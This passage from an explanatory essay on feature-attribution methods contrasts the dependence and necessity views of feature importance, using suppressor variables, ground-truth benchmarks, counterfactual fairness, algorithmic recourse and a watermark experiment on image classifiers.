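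A tester could also change X2 in the world. Suppose X2 acts on X1 in the Gaussian example. The tester replaces each case's X2 with that of another case and adjusts X1 to match the new noise. The output stays the same in every case, so accuracy remains at 96.9%. Explanation B passes because it correctly implies that X2 makes no difference, and explanation A fails.

A faithfulness test therefore cannot be used to choose between the two views, because the tester must first choose which kind of change counts, and the views differ on exactly that. The SAP cannot be used either, since it restates the dependence view. Wilming and colleagues observe that faithfulness metrics can themselves be regarded as attribution methods. For example, permutation importance would get a perfect score on a test that shuffles features, because both make the same calculation.

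### Ground truth from the data or from the model

Researchers who build benchmarks with known answers face the same choice. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ground truth. One comes from the process that generated the data and identifies the features responsible for the target. The other comes from the model and identifies the features that influence its predictions, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. Wilming, Haufe and their colleagues use the first kind in their benchmarks, while Miró-Nicolau and colleagues choose the second.

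They define the importance of part of an input as the model's output for the full input minus its output after they alter that part. They build on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds made of six parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. For example, they remove the wings from an image and measure how much the output changes. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images are familiar to the model. They also turn the birds' outlines into time series. For tables of numbers, they lower one feature by one of 100 small steps.

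Under the last rule, the suppressor in the Gaussian example, X2, is slightly more important than X1. Lowering X1 by a small step reduces the classifier's output by 0.703 times the step, while lowering X2 raises it by 0.711 times the step. An explanation that gives X2 zero importance is therefore wrong under this rule, though it would be right if the ground truth came from the data.

The researchers compared nine attribution methods with their ground truth, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. The best score was 0.38 on images and 0.52 on time series. On tables, the gradient scored 0.98 and LIME 0.56. The gradient scored well largely because it measures nearly the same thing as the ground truth. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes, and the ground truth is the change after one small step. The target in the table task also tends to rise with each of its three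 features. If the features are independent, each one is associated with the target and the two kinds of ground truth agree on which features matter, so the task does not test suppression.

When a model is poor, the two kinds of ground truth differ even without suppressors. The time-series classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 0.63. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that the importance of each part of the input to this classifier is still well defined. A ground truth taken from the data would be the same for a much better classifier, so an accurate explanation of the weak one could score badly because the classifier had missed something.

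### Different purposes

Haufe and colleagues accept that several notions of correctness can coexist, so they propose that researchers find out what people need, turn those needs into formal requirements, and only then design methods. They admit that no formal proof can show that a requirement matches the need behind it, so they recommend seeking agreement across disciplines and professions.

The SAP is one such requirement. Haufe and colleagues say it is necessary for checking models, making scientific discoveries and finding targets for intervention, but they do not list removing unused inputs as one of these purposes.

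The necessity view suits a developer who wants to delete unused inputs, because a score of zero for X2 could lead the developer to delete a feature that the model needs. The developer must still decide whether to retrain the model after removing an input. Suppose the classifier splits the suppressor's weight equally between X2 and the second sensor, which records exactly the same noise. Setting one sensor's reading to zero lowers accuracy from 96.9% to 93.9%, but retraining without that sensor restores it to 96.9%, because the classifier moves all the weight to the other. Testing without retraining would therefore lead the developer to keep an input that could safely be removed.

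**Checking for discrimination.** *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) analyses a car-insurance case with the same structure as the hiring model that uses sex only to remove its influence on another feature. In this case, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than others and have no more accidents, so race is a pure suppressor.

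In a numerical version, let U be aggressiveness, with variance 1, and let A be race, coded 1 for half of the drivers and 0 for the rest. The preference for red cars is X = A + U, and the accident rate is Y = U.

| Prediction | Weight on race | Difference between equally aggressive drivers of different races | Score that the SAP requires for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × X | None | 0.8 | 0 |
| X − A | −1 | 0 | 0 |
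| X − 2 × A | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The first prediction is the best available without race, but it leads to higher charges for one group for no good reason. The second uses race to remove this difference and is also perfectly accurate. Kusner and colleagues prove that, for linear models with this structure, a predictor that uses only the car is unfair by their definition, and adding race makes it fair.

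Someone who treats a large weight on race as proof of discrimination would reject the fair model and accept the unfair one. The dependence view avoids this false alarm because it gives race a score of zero in the second row. But it also requires a score of zero in the third row, where the model overcorrects and undercharges one group. The SAP concerns the association between race and accidents, which is the same for every model.

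The regulator needs to know whether the model's output varies with race. A pattern measures this, and its value for race is 0.2 in the first row, 0 in the second and −0.25 in the third. To obtain the first value, the analyst must include race in the calculation even though the model does not use it. The non-zero values violate the SAP, because race is independent of the target, but they show which models are unfair.

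This defence of using race has limits. If the law forbids race as an input, a regulator has to know that the model contains it, whatever its role. The second model also gives different predictions for two drivers with the same car preference but different races. Kusner and colleagues answer that these drivers differ in aggressiveness. Adding race also doesn't make the predictor fair if the other feature itself affects the target, as when people's neighbourhood affects how often the police arrest them.

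Even an output that varies with a protected attribute may be acceptable. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) gives the example of a severe visual impairment that reduces a person's ability to drive. It seems fair to predict accidents partly from driving ability, even though the impairment affects that ability.

**Finding disease markers.** The two questions in Ewald and colleagues' biomarker example require different views. Someone looking for signs of a disease needs the dependence view, because the necessity view could prompt a futile search for a link between the disease and age. Someone choosing which measurements to include in a diagnostic test needs the necessity view.

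A marker doesn't have to cause the disease. Clark and colleagues describe a genetic disposition that causes both the symptoms behind a diagnosis and visible changes in a scan. The scan is associated with the diagnosis only through this shared cause, but it can be a reliable marker if both causal links are stable.

Haufe and colleagues suggest that explanations could reveal a complex interaction of unknown genetic factors that standard statistics would miss. But if two genes act like the switches of the lamp, the SAP requires a score of zero for both. Testing each gene for marginal and conditional dependence would not help, because the results would match those for a suppressor. The researcher would have to test the pair together and use causal knowledge to interpret the result.

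**Changing an outcome.** Algorithmic recourse is advice about what to change after an unfavourable decision. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) distinguish acceptance, where the model's decision changes, from improvement, where the target changes. In their example, a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who are likely to have Covid. A visitor could gain acceptance by hiding the symptoms with cough drops, but would be just as likely to be infected.

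The same thing can happen with a suppressor, because changing X2's value can change the decision without affecting Y. The dependence view would rule out advice to change X2, but not advice to suppress symptoms, because symptoms are associated with infection. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) explains that features can affect a prediction without affecting the target.

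Advice has to account for how one feature affects another. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, derive a formula for the best action when the cost of effort rises with its square. If costs are the same for every feature, the recommended effort on a feature is proportional to how much one unit of effort raises the model's output, including through other features. Suppose again that X2 acts on X1 in the Gaussian example. The values for X2 are

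ignoring the effect on X1: −0.711

including it: −0.711 + 1.012 × 0.703 = 0.

Advice that ignores the causal link puts slightly more effort into X2 than into X1. Including the link removes all effort from X2, but the advice is still to raise X1, which would not improve Y because X1 is an effect of Y.

König and colleagues avoid this by recommending only actions on causes of the target. They look for the cheapest action that gives a sufficiently high probability of improvement:

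P(target is favourable after the action | the person's original features).

Neither feature in the Gaussian example causes Y, so there would be nothing to recommend. Calculating this probability requires causal knowledge that neither the necessity view nor the dependence view provides.

Advice that only gets an applicant accepted may also stop working. Avasarala and colleagues give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. If many people do this, the lender's predictions become less accurate, and the lender may retrain the model so that the trick no longer works. König and colleagues add that a lender who guarantees acceptance for such actions commits to making wrong decisions.

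König and colleagues argue that an explanation for contesting a decision must reflect the model's reasons, while one for recourse must reflect the real process. Suppose a clerk entered the wrong value for X2. Correcting it changes only the recorded number, but that may change the decision. The necessity view would draw attention to X2, whereas an explanation that scored X2 at zero would hide the error from the person contesting the decision.

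### The watermark experiment

These comparisons assume that attribution methods reflect something about the model or the data. Clark and colleagues tested this on their cat and dog classifiers, which they had trained on images with watermarks tied to the class, watermarks balanced between the classes, or no watermarks. They gave every network the same test images with and without a watermark and applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP. They then divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average importance in the whole image, so a value of 1 means the two averages were equal.

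The value was about 2 for images with a watermark and about 1 for images without one, regardless of how the researchers trained the network. The table shows how much of the variation each difference explained.

| Difference | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Test image with or without a watermark | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Network trained with class-linked or balanced watermarks | 0.02 to 0.03 |

Attribution thus followed how visible the watermark was and hardly reflected its link to the class. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the networks, gave similar results.

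Under the dependence view, a highlighted watermark is therefore poor evidence that the watermark is associated with the class. This does not show that the watermark is highlighted because of suppression. The watermark received less importance in networks trained with balanced watermarks than in networks trained without watermarks, and if suppression were the reason, it should have received more.

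The result is also a problem for anyone using these methods to find features that a model needs. Networks trained with class-linked watermarks relied on them, while networks trained with balanced watermarks performed about equally well with or without them. Yet the methods assigned the watermark almost the same importance in both kinds of network. This is evidence against the methods, but it does not show that either definition of importance is wrong.

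Some of the importance given to the watermark may still describe the networks accurately. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images, but 0.87 on images with balanced watermarks and 0.85 on images with class-linked ones. The watermark affected their outputs, so a method that is true to the model should give it some importance, even though these networks had learned no association with it and could classify images without it.

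Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones, and repeated the experiment. The images looked the same and the networks performed about as well as before. Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present. Integrated gradients did the same for networks trained with watermarks, probably because that method's scores scale with each pixel's distance from the baseline, which is usually zero. The reversed encoding gives the bright watermark lower numbers, so it tends to get lower scores.

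A second experiment, on 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, gave similar results for the lightness of whole images. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter images than in darker ones, whether or not lightness had been linked to the class in training. The exception was deconvolution, an older method for visualising what a network responds to.

The watermark experiment may understate what attribution maps can reveal, because the researchers ignored whether each score was positive or negative. The signs might distinguish a class-linked watermark, which should push predictions towards "dog", from a balanced one, which need not push them consistently in either direction. The researchers also tested only one type of network and left the methods at their default settings. But ignoring the signs does not explain why representing the same colours with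 different numbers could reverse the effect of a watermark on its importance.
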